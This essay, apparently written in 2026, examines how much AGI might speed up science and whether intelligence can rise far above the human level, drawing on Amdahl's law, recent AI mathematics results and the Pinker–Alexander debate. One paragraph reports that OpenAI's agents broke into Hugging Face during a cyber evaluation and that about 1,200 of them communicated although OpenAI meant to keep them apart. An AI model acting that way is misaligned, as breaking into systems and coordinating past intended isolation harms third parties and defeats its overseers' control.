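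The largest estimates come from people who expect rapid progress after AGI. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises the view of Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, that there could soon be "billions of AI agents", better than the best people at almost everything and much faster. A billion workers at human speed would take about 170 times the computing power of the example, and at ten times human speed about 1,700 times. Copying a model doesn't add computing power, so running that many would take many more chips, much more efficient models or both. Christiano expects AI to speed up the research that produces them.

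Making an AGI more efficient could add the equivalent of a large country's workforce, which no earlier improvement in software has done. Davidson pointed out that running today's chatbot ten times more efficiently mostly makes it cheaper, whereas the same improvement to an AGI would be like going from 30 million workers to 300 million.

The observed numbers of agents are far smaller. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated and, in its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration ...*, counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI must have been running more in total, since this was one evaluation. The evaluation shows that more than a thousand copies can work at once and communicate, though these were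 not AGIs and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

Spending also gives an indication of how much computing power AI agents use. Patel reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day per person in early summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. At $2 an hour, the rental price Erdil assumed for an H100, $7,000 would pay for about 146 chips running day and night. The true number is probably lower, because OpenAI may well value its agents at more than the cost of the chips, but it is still as much computing power as a small company might rent.

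### What a copy would cost

The number of copies a company could run differs from the number it would pay for. In the illustrative example, training would occupy about 290,000 H100s if it used 40 per cent of their capacity. Running 5.8 million human-level AI workers on those chips would put twenty on each. At $2 an hour per chip, each worker would cost ten cents an hour.

The cost would rise to 50 cents an hour if the chips ran copies a fifth as efficiently, and to $50 an hour if a second of human work also took 1,000 tokens. At $50 an hour, a person would be cheaper in many occupations, so an AGI could match people at every intellectual task and still replace few of them at first.

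At the lower costs, the price of chips would rise. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, reports Patel's argument for this. If a single H100 could run a software engineer as good as a human one, its owner could charge close to an engineer's pay for it. Nobody would rent it out for $2 an hour if a customer would pay fifty times as much. Patel therefore expects computing power to become more expensive as models improve, even though each chip gets more done.

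His argument depends on chips remaining scarce compared with the valuable work they could do. Owners would put the first copies to work where they earned most, perhaps on software or AI research, and people with less profitable uses would have to wait. High rents would give chip manufacturers a strong reason to build more factories, but that takes years. Until then, the price of hiring a human-level AI could stay well above the low cost of running it.

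## What does faster thought gain when experiments and people keep their pace?

A company that could run millions of human-level AI workers for cents an hour would have more researchers than any country. How much more it would discover depends on how much of research is thinking. A cancer researcher reads and plans, but she also has to wait for cells to divide, for patients to join a trial and for mice to grow old, which they won't do any faster if she has more colleagues.

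Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine Wired, objected in 2008 to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He called this belief "thinkism" in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He imagines that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on the web on 12 February 2045, and he expects "not much" to happen the next day. The believers he had in mind expected such an AI to solve protein folding within hours, order custom proteins by email and assemble nanotechnology from them days later. Kelly replies that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Getting that data requires experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years.

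Kelly grants that AI will speed up science and ask questions no human would. He denies only that the results would arrive at once. He goes too far when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider, since theorists sometimes find something new in old data. In 1915 Einstein explained a long-known oddity in the orbit of Mercury without new observations. But he also predicted how much the sun bends starlight, and astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to test that. Kelly concludes that his readers can relax. Whether they can depends on how much faster science would go if only the thinking sped up, and he doesn't estimate that.

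### What one slow step costs

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, considered a similar problem in 1967, when engineers hoped to make programs faster by adding processors. Extra processors help only with the parts of a program that can run side by side. The formula that now carries his name, Amdahl's law, gives the speed-up of the whole job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets.

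In a ten-year project with seven years of thinking and three years of waiting for experiments, p is 0.7. If an AI does the thinking a hundred times faster, the seven years shrink to 26 days, but the experiments still take three years. The whole project then takes 3.07 years, which is 3.3 times faster. An infinitely fast AI would save only the remaining 26 days, so no value of s can raise the speed-up above 3.33.

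| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Where experiments take up much of the time, the first tenfold increase in thinking speed brings most of the gain. An AGI that thought a million times faster than a person would then finish the work only a little sooner than one that thought ten times faster. The difference would be large in a field that is nearly all thought.

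The value of p is hard to estimate because people think while they wait. A chemist plans her next experiment while the current one runs, and planning faster would not make the current result arrive sooner. So p should count only the time when thinking holds up the project, which may be much less than the total time its staff spend thinking.

Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, but a field can run many projects at once. With ten times as many researchers, and enough laboratories, money and patients, a field could start ten times as many three-year projects, and three years later results would arrive ten times as often. This helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Five three-year trials in a row take fifteen years, however many others run alongside them. Kelly expects research on ageing to depend on this kind of sequence.

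### Shortening the experiments

Experiments can also be sped up. In the ten-year project, halving the time for experiments would save 15 per cent at today's speed of thought. If thinking were a hundred times faster, the same change would cut the project by nearly half, from 3.07 years to 1.57. Faster thinking therefore makes shortening experiments much more worthwhile, and a large AI workforce would presumably spend much of its effort on that.

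Choosing better experiments would help. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a company that picked candidates well enough to double its success rate would need half as many trials for each drug it brought to market. It could also test a hundred variants at once instead of one after another, which would cost more but take no longer than a single test. New tools can shorten a step by much more. The Human Genome Project, which ended in 2003, took thirteen years to read one human genome, and a modern machine can do it in about a day.

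Simulation can replace some experiments. Kelly accepts this but insists that people must still test simulations against the real thing, however long that takes. Protein folding, the problem in the scenario he mocked, supports both sides. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months or years per protein. DeepMind had trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. AlphaFold therefore depended on slow experiments, but nobody had to repeat them for each new protein.

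Moderna's Covid vaccine took far less time to design than to test. The company settled on the design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. Earlier vaccines had usually taken years. Money and urgency did far more than cleverness to shorten the work after design. Companies overlapped the phases of their trials, built up production before they had results and enrolled about 30,000 volunteers at a time when many people were catching the disease.

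Some waits are harder to shorten. To find out whether a drug adds ten years to people's lives, researchers would have to follow the people taking it for decades or find an early sign, such as something in the blood, that reliably predicts how long they will live. Checking such a sign also takes decades, unless someone has already stored blood from people whose later lives are on record. A capable AI might learn a lot from those samples.

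### Amodei's estimate for biology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to put a number on all this in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence gains little where something else is scarce. He names five such things:

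- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and machinery
- data that nobody has collected yet
- systems so complex or chaotic that even a very good mind can't predict them
- people, with their laws, habits and right to refuse
- the laws of physics

Amodei finds it equally implausible that AI would transform everything at once and that a large group of AI geniuses would make little difference. He expects the pace of experiments and people to limit AI heavily at first, and AI to find ways around many of these limits later. In biology, he expects AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace.

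Faster thinking alone could make a single project ten times faster only if thinking took up at least 90 per cent of its time. In the example where thinking takes 70 per cent, the whole project would have to fit into one year. Thinking would take 26 days of that, so the experiments would have to shrink from three years to about eleven months, a little more than threefold. Amodei counts on AI to speed up experiments too. He describes it as a virtual biologist that does everything biologists do, including designing experiments, directing people in the laboratory and inventing new methods. Given what happened to genome sequencing, a threefold cut seems achievable for many laboratory steps, but it is much more doubtful for long trials in people. Running more projects at once could make up some of the difference.

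Two years later, we can't yet judge from biology whether he was right, because his five to ten years begin only when AI of the kind he describes exists. He had in mind millions of copies working ten to a hundred times faster than people, but the swarm that OpenAI used for its best-known mathematical result in September 2026 had at most 10,000 agents. AI has, however, changed a good deal in fields that don't have to wait for cells to grow. If Kelly is right about what slows science down, AI should speed up mathematics more than it speeds up work that depends on the outside world.

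Mathematics also suits AI because a computer can check many answers automatically, which makes it easier to train a model and discard its mistakes. So rapid progress in mathematics would fit Kelly's view but wouldn't prove that experiments hold back the other fields.

### Mathematics

The Millennium Prize problem that OpenAI's AI worked on for 88 hours concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in these equations always stays smooth, or whether it can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which OpenAI published on 8 September 2026, contains a proof that a blow-up can happen.

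According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems on 1 September, at first with about 100 agents and later with as many as 10,000. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens. That is about 1,800 years of full-time work if ten tokens match one second of human thought, or 18 years if it takes a thousand. Most of the speed came from running many agents at once, because 130 billion tokens in 88 hours is only about 41 a second for each of 10,000 agents. The rate per agent would be somewhat higher after accounting for the smaller number of agents early on.

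The 88 hours cover the last stretch of a longer effort, much of it by other people. The mathematician Martin Hairer said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related equations for nearly a year, also with AI, and released their results hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that the pair kept in its coding tool. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen them, but The Pioneer reported that the company couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

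Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, conclude that a computer has confirmed OpenAI's theorem but that the argument in the written paper still needs ordinary peer review. Alongside the paper, OpenAI published a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The three compared the two versions and found that they differ. In one place the paper claims an estimate that requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen told the Hindustan Times (*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026) that he thinks the Lean code contains a solution.

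The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* (2026) explains that the institute won't consider a prize until a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it, and that OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money. OpenAI's proof lets an outside force push the fluid, which the official problem allows. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a paper claiming a blow-up without that force, but they left out a file of numerical data that others need to check the result fully.

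OpenAI released a much larger batch of results on 6 October. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that it consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, chosen after the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) puts the computing for an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

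Checking OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts has taken longer than producing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within a day over a sign error. The error broke an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on that paper. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that at the end of November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the batch to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some perhaps serious, among the proofs that no computer has checked. If an expert needed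 a month to referee each manuscript, all 722 would take about sixty years of expert time.

A computer can remove much of that delay. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread out. He had worked on it with Anthropic's Claude for about six weeks. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to referee by reading. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified both the statement and the proof the next day.

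Mathematicians now have to wait for explanations of some new proofs. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard of Oxford was delighted that the hypothesis had been proved but pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof. He told NPR that it was also very difficult to get any human understanding out of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Buckmaster thinks that deeper insight into the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift, but knowing only that an idealised fluid can blow up doesn't give engineers those models.

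Waiting for people to understand a result slows progress only where people have to do the next piece of work. An AI could use a certified theorem in its next proof without waiting for anyone to explain it, so mathematics could move ahead much faster than mathematicians can follow. Someone would still have to judge whether the formal statement captures the question people care about. That judgment can be difficult, and software can't settle it by checking the steps of the proof. In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and a committee of physicists at first kept the 1,147 pages private. After the release, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), rejected the claim that this solved half of another Millennium problem. He also objected to OpenAI describing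 a related construction as a completion of the Standard Model, since it leaves out the Higgs field.

### From code to finished software

Software needs few physical experiments, but people still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it with other systems and take responsibility for releasing it to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, while software releases rose by only 30 per cent.

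Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what could produce such a gap. Suppose coding had taken up about 36 per cent of the time, a plausible share for a programming team. If coding then became 2.8 times faster and everything else kept its pace, releases would come out 1.3 times faster. But the 180 per cent is the top of a range, and a count of releases doesn't show how long each one took. Programmers might also have put more code into each release, or written more code that nobody needed.

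He and colleagues (2026) measured a stage between writing code and releasing it, the pull request, in which a programmer submits a set of changes for others to review and add to the main program. They found that programmers created pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline rate. If reviewers could handle only as many as before, just over half of them would be left waiting, and the queue would grow every week. Firms can respond by hiring reviewers, submitting less or letting AI do the reviewing.

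Much of the delay in software comes from people checking the work. A company can drop those checks if it is willing to let more mistakes reach its customers, and automated tests can replace some of the checks at little risk, as in the port of Bun. A drug company can automate its paperwork and choose better drug candidates, but it still has to give the drug to patients and wait to see what happens.

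## Is intelligence a quantity that can rise far above the human level?

A scientist who thinks better than her colleagues, not just faster, can skip some experiments because she foresees that they will fail. Machines that thought much better than people might therefore avoid some of the delays that hold back machines that are only faster. How much they could gain depends on how far intelligence can rise above the human level, and people who expect the most from AI usually think it can rise a long way.

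Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used a diagram in his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) to argue that intelligence can rise far above the human level. His scale of intelligence includes other animals, and on it a dull person and Einstein are almost the same point, far above the chimpanzee. Most of us picture a shorter scale, with the dull person at one end and Einstein at the other. But people differ little in the design of their brains, whereas a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Even a dull person can hold a conversation and plan next summer's holiday, which no chimpanzee can do.

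If the diagram is right, an AI that improved steadily would take a long time to reach the dull person's level but would overtake Einstein soon afterwards. There would also be no particular reason for its improvement to stop there. The birth canal limited the size of human brains and the available food limited their energy use, but neither limit applies to a data centre.

Machines have crossed the human range at very different speeds. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack played tournament chess like a weak club player, and another thirty years passed before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Progress in mathematics was much faster. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls a debate in 2022 about why GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two, and by September 2026 OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Companies spent far more on language models than anyone had spent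 on chess, so we can't infer the width of the human range from these speeds. We can't infer it from the diagram either, because Yudkowsky chose its distances by judgement, since nobody has a unit for measuring them.

### Looking for a unit

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn the definition into a sum:

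intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum covers every environment that a computer program could produce. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.

Suppose there were only two environments, one with a K of 3 bits and a weight of 1/8, and the other with a K of 5 bits and a weight of 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other has an intelligence of 0.1. An agent that earns 0.6 in the simpler environment and 0.8 in the other also has an intelligence of 0.1, even though it copes with both environments and the first agent copes with only one.

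The formula gives an exact meaning to the claim that a machine is more intelligent than any person, even if the machine is worse at some things. A theoretical agent that Hutter called AIXI achieves the maximum score. But AIXI needs unlimited computing power, and there is no general method for calculating K, so nobody knows how far people are below the maximum or how much of that gap a machine could close in practice. The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the shortest programs. And doubling an agent's score wouldn't necessarily double what it can achieve in a laboratory or a war.

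Some people talk about intelligence as something we can multiply. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Wang's warning about a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". IQ can't be used to define "1,000 times smarter", because an IQ score is a person's rank among other people and the scale has no true zero. A person who scores 150 isn't one and a half times as intelligent as a person who scores 100. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about one person in 30,000 scores 160 or higher. A score of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, which is more than nine times the number of people alive.

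### One ability or many

Kelly, who coined "thinkism", argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone, but we don't call either one smarter than us.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 1 April 2017) parodies arguments that machines cannot be far more intelligent than people. It gives seven mock proofs that no machine can be larger than a person. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, volume, weight or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and any machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. Another is that people already have universal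 largeness because they can stand on one another's shoulders, which resembles Deutsch's view that human understanding is already universal.

The parody is effective against Kelly's claim that comparisons across many dimensions are meaningless. We may not know whether a short, fat man is larger than a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is larger than both. Similarly, however we ranked squirrels, a machine that did better than people at nearly everything would be more intelligent than people.

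But a parody can't show that such a machine is possible, and the comparison with size is less encouraging than it looks. A person scaled up to twice the height would weigh eight times as much but have bones only four times as strong, so we can't extrapolate from short people to tall people to giants. Ships can be enormous because they are made of steel and float on water. Other designs needn't share the limits of the human one, but each has some limits, which we can find only by looking at how it works.

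The computer scientist François Chollet objected to the single scale for another reason in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He thinks intelligence is always fitted to a body and surroundings, and he asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats any other on average across all possible problems. The theorem is correct but has little bearing here, because the problems we meet are a small and orderly selection of the possible ones. Objects stay where we leave them, and the same physics holds in every laboratory. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight for much the same reason. A mind that uses such regularities well can be good at a very wide range of things.

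Even if Gödel's theorem means that every machine will meet statements it can't decide, a machine could still outthink everyone alive. Some critics argue as if it would have to be perfect. A reader's comment on Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argues that, because of such statements, machines will always need human help. The last of Garfinkel and colleagues' seven proofs also relies on Gödel.

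### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to debate the dangers of AI. Pinker declined six days later, calling formal debates a spectator sport, and made his case in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI and ends in "perfect omniscience". He argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

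Alexander replied that his case doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass people. He pointed out that Pinker had doubted each generation's prospects since 2019. As late as 2023, when language models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was alive in the afternoon, Pinker doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander accepts that progress will level off somewhere, but he sees no good argument that it will do so just before AI reaches the human level.

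Pinker has conceded part of this. He admitted underestimating how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter.

Alexander is right that a limit at exactly the human level would be an odd coincidence, unless something ties AI to people. Training data might do so, because a model that learns by predicting what people wrote might get only as good as the best of them. But engineers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which lets a model learn from its own attempts. OpenAI's model can't have copied its Navier–Stokes proof from an existing text. Training data might still limit models in fields where only people can judge the answers.

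Pinker's point about observation, which Kelly also made against thinkism, is harder to dismiss. In 2023 Pinker wrote to the commentator Richard Hanania that people who fear AI treat intelligence as "magical pixie dust". Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* records that Pinker instead described intelligence as a gadget that computes particular outputs useful in particular worlds. Pinker agreed that silicon could in principle duplicate a brain's computations, but thought that building something with 100 trillion connections might prove impractical.

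Pinker (2026) continued the exchange in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which attacked *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligence cures most diseases, ends poverty and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. This single system excels at medicine, economics, politics and war, and Pinker doubts that more intelligence alone will produce such all-round power.

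### What a common factor proves

Alexander also offers evidence that abilities rise together. Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They call this common factor g, for general intelligence, and Pinker himself defends it as a measure of people. Alexander cites studies that he says found something similar in rats, primates and birds, the last by MacLean and colleagues. He suggests that general ability across species may depend on little more than the number of neurons.

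These studies concern two different kinds of general factor. A general factor among rats means that rats that do well at one task tend to do well at others, which could be because some rats are healthier. A general factor across species means that the same pattern holds between species, which differences in health between individual rats can't explain. Only the factor across species bears on Yudkowsky's scale, and the evidence for it comes from animals that already exist.

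Pinker had answered the appeal to g in 2022, in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that Hanania quotes. He called g "completely irrelevant to AI" because it measures differences among people within a narrow range. He compared it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Good swimmers may also be better than average at fencing and shooting, but he argued that this explains nothing about how bodies work, and that extrapolating from it to a "superathlete" is fantasy.

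The evidence from AI covers a wider range of ability than the differences between people. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the scores of 77 language models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, school mathematics, programming and several languages. The weighted average of the eight scores that best captured the differences between models accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation. Two more weighted averages, one reflecting mostly mathematics and programming and the other mostly programming, brought the total to about 97 per cent.

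A share of 80 per cent is high: if all eight benchmarks had the same spread and every pair had the same correlation r, the share would be (1 + 7r)/8, so 80 per cent would require a correlation of about 0.77. But Alexander overstates the finding when he writes that one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance on "any benchmark". The figure is for these eight together, and it could be much lower for one of them or for a ninth.

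Such a number can be useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. Within each model family, every tenfold increase in the computing power used in training raised the general score by about the same amount. Pinker's pentathlon score has no known equivalent of computing power, an input that a coach could keep increasing to make athletes better at all five sports.

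The common factor may nonetheless reflect little more than which models were tested. If a school gave the same tests to five-year-olds and eighteen-year-olds, age alone would produce a strong general factor, because the older children would do better at everything. The 77 models differ enormously in how much computing went into them, which could have the same effect. The finding would still matter to a company deciding whether to train a larger model, but it wouldn't show that the models have one underlying ability.

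The method also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-5, both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. If every model scores zero, the scores don't vary, so they would not lower the share of variation that the general factor explains. Some people object that AI is "spiky", meaning very good at some things and poor at others. Alexander answers that if AI keeps improving, he expects even its weak abilities to exceed ours eventually. That is plausible for abilities that are improving slowly, but not for one that stays at zero until somebody has a new idea.

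Most tests also can't show how far above people a model is. Chollet later designed a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI to measure how well AI handles unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent under the standard set-up, six months after the best score was about half a per cent. People can solve all of the puzzles, so a model slightly better than people and one vastly better could both score 100 per cent.

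### When more intelligence stops paying

Even if intelligence can rise far above the human level, the extra intelligence might not be very useful. Hanania argued this in a 2023 article on diminishing returns to intelligence and what they mean for AI. It is clearly true of some tasks. A genius can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the child can always force a draw. Better reasoning helps weather forecasters less the further ahead they look, because tiny errors in today's measurements grow until they make the forecast useless, probably within about two weeks.

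The limit could also lie in thinking itself. In a public debate in June 2026, transcribed in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* (Shapira, 2026), a challenger compared intelligence to the smoothness of a polished ball. He said people might already be nearly smooth, with only a few levels of intelligence left above them. He also suggested that a godlike AI might need more electricity than there is on Earth. Shapira replied that a human brain runs on 20 watts. This suggests that human-level thinking needn't use much power, but it doesn't show how much a much better mind would need.

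Go is a useful test of the first point, because professionals had studied the game for centuries and had good reason to think they played it well. Around New Year 2017, a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo played leading professionals online and won all sixty games, which showed that people had played much less well than they thought. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practice on millions of games, so we can't assume that people fall equally short in running a company or judging a witness.

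Diminishing returns also matter less in a contest. Under the chess rating system, two equal players each expect to score 50 per cent. A player who is 400 points stronger expects about 91 per cent, and one who is 800 points stronger expects about 99 per cent. Returns diminish, since the first 400 points add 41 percentage points and the next 400 add only 8, but the weaker player loses the large majority of games in both cases. Hanania's argument is therefore reassuring about tasks where people and machines work on the same problem, but much less so about contests such as markets, wars and elections.

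### Chimpanzees, toddlers and culture

Yudkowsky's case for his scale rests mostly on the comparison with chimpanzees. If a brain three times larger took our ancestors from termite sticks to spacecraft, another step of the same size might have an equally dramatic effect. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers another explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He thinks people owe most of their power to culture, the stock of tools, skills and habits that each generation learns from the last and adds to, and that a single person would not be very capable without it.

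One of Henrich's cases is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia in 1860–61 and ran out of food at Cooper Creek. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there comfortably, ate cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo but not to prepare it properly, which left it poisonous. Burke and Wills died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had human brains and a strong motive to solve the problem, but they couldn't work out in a few weeks what the local people had learned over generations.

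In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or choosing a tool. The other six were social, such as following a person's gaze or copying a solution that someone had just shown them.

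| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees at the physical tasks but about twice as well at the social ones. If they were simply further along a single scale, they should have done better at both. The results fit the idea that people are born with a special talent for learning from others, and that the rest of our advantage comes later, from what we learn.

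The study has weaknesses. A human ran every test, so the apes, unlike the children, had to read the signals of another species. The children were also very young. By the age of ten they would have far outperformed the chimpanzees on physical tasks too, and culture may not explain all of that advantage. A chimpanzee raised in a human home is surrounded by culture but never learns algebra. So the human brain must contribute something, even if it is mainly the ability to learn from others.

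Henrich's account weakens the argument that a superintelligence would surpass us as we surpassed chimpanzees. If our ancestors crossed a threshold when they became able to build on one another's discoveries, most of the gap in power between humans and chimpanzees developed afterwards, over many thousands of years, while brains hardly changed. A mind somewhat better than ours might not cross a second threshold, because we don't know whether one exists.

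If culture made people powerful, a population of AIs that added to it faster than we do could still become much more powerful than we are, even if none of them thought more deeply than a clever person. A language model starts with a large part of human culture because it has read so much of what people have written. Once one copy has learned something, engineers can give that knowledge to all the others, which schools can't do with their pupils.

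History offers some support for this. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* gives the example of the Spanish conquistadors, who used fairly small advantages in technology and planning to dominate people whose brains were no different from theirs. Smallpox and many thousands of Indigenous allies also helped them. Similarly, in Mark Twain's novel *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court*, an engineer who lands in medieval England passes for a magician because of what he knows, including the date of an eclipse. The blog post *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) uses the novel to suggest that future people could be as far beyond us as the engineer was beyond Merlin.

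AIs would inherit only the recorded part of culture. The Yandruwandha taught their children to prepare nardoo by showing them how, and nurses and machinists learn much of what they know the same way. AIs could pick up some of this knowledge from video or by working alongside people, but they would have to discover the rest by trial and error.

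## Do the consequences depend on the amount of intelligence or on the machine that supplies it?

If millions of AIs could become powerful by sharing what they learn, although none of them thinks more deeply than a clever person, it may not matter much what sort of machine they are. This idea leads to a more general argument, which treats an AGI simply as a new source of intelligence:

1. People created every technology by using their intelligence.
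2. What a civilisation can do grows with the amount of intelligence at its disposal.
3. Equal amounts of intelligence have equal effects, whatever supplies them.
4. So the size of the consequences depends on the amount of intelligence and not on the machine that supplies it.

Yudkowsky argues for the first two points in his essay *The Power of Intelligence* (2007). He notes that the human brain weighs about three pounds and the body has no claws or armour, yet people have walked on the Moon. He mocks the claim that intelligence is no match for guns or money, since people needed intelligence to invent both. To the objection that success also takes charisma, he answers that charisma comes from the brain too.

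Yudkowsky uses "intelligence" to mean everything a brain does, including persuading and leading other people. This definition makes the claim about technology hard to deny, but it also sets a high standard for machines. A system that can prove theorems but can't lead a meeting is less intelligent by this definition than its mathematical ability suggests.

Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) argues that there will be AI at the human level, that it will lead to AI above that level, and that this will lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers considers simulated brains, artificial evolution, machine learning and ordinary programming, and only one of them has to work for his argument to hold. But the step past the human level requires what he calls an extendible method, one that people can improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children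 isn't such a method, and copying a brain may not be one either, because a more accurate scan makes the copy more faithful but no cleverer. So on this argument, the kind of machine can affect how intelligent AI becomes.

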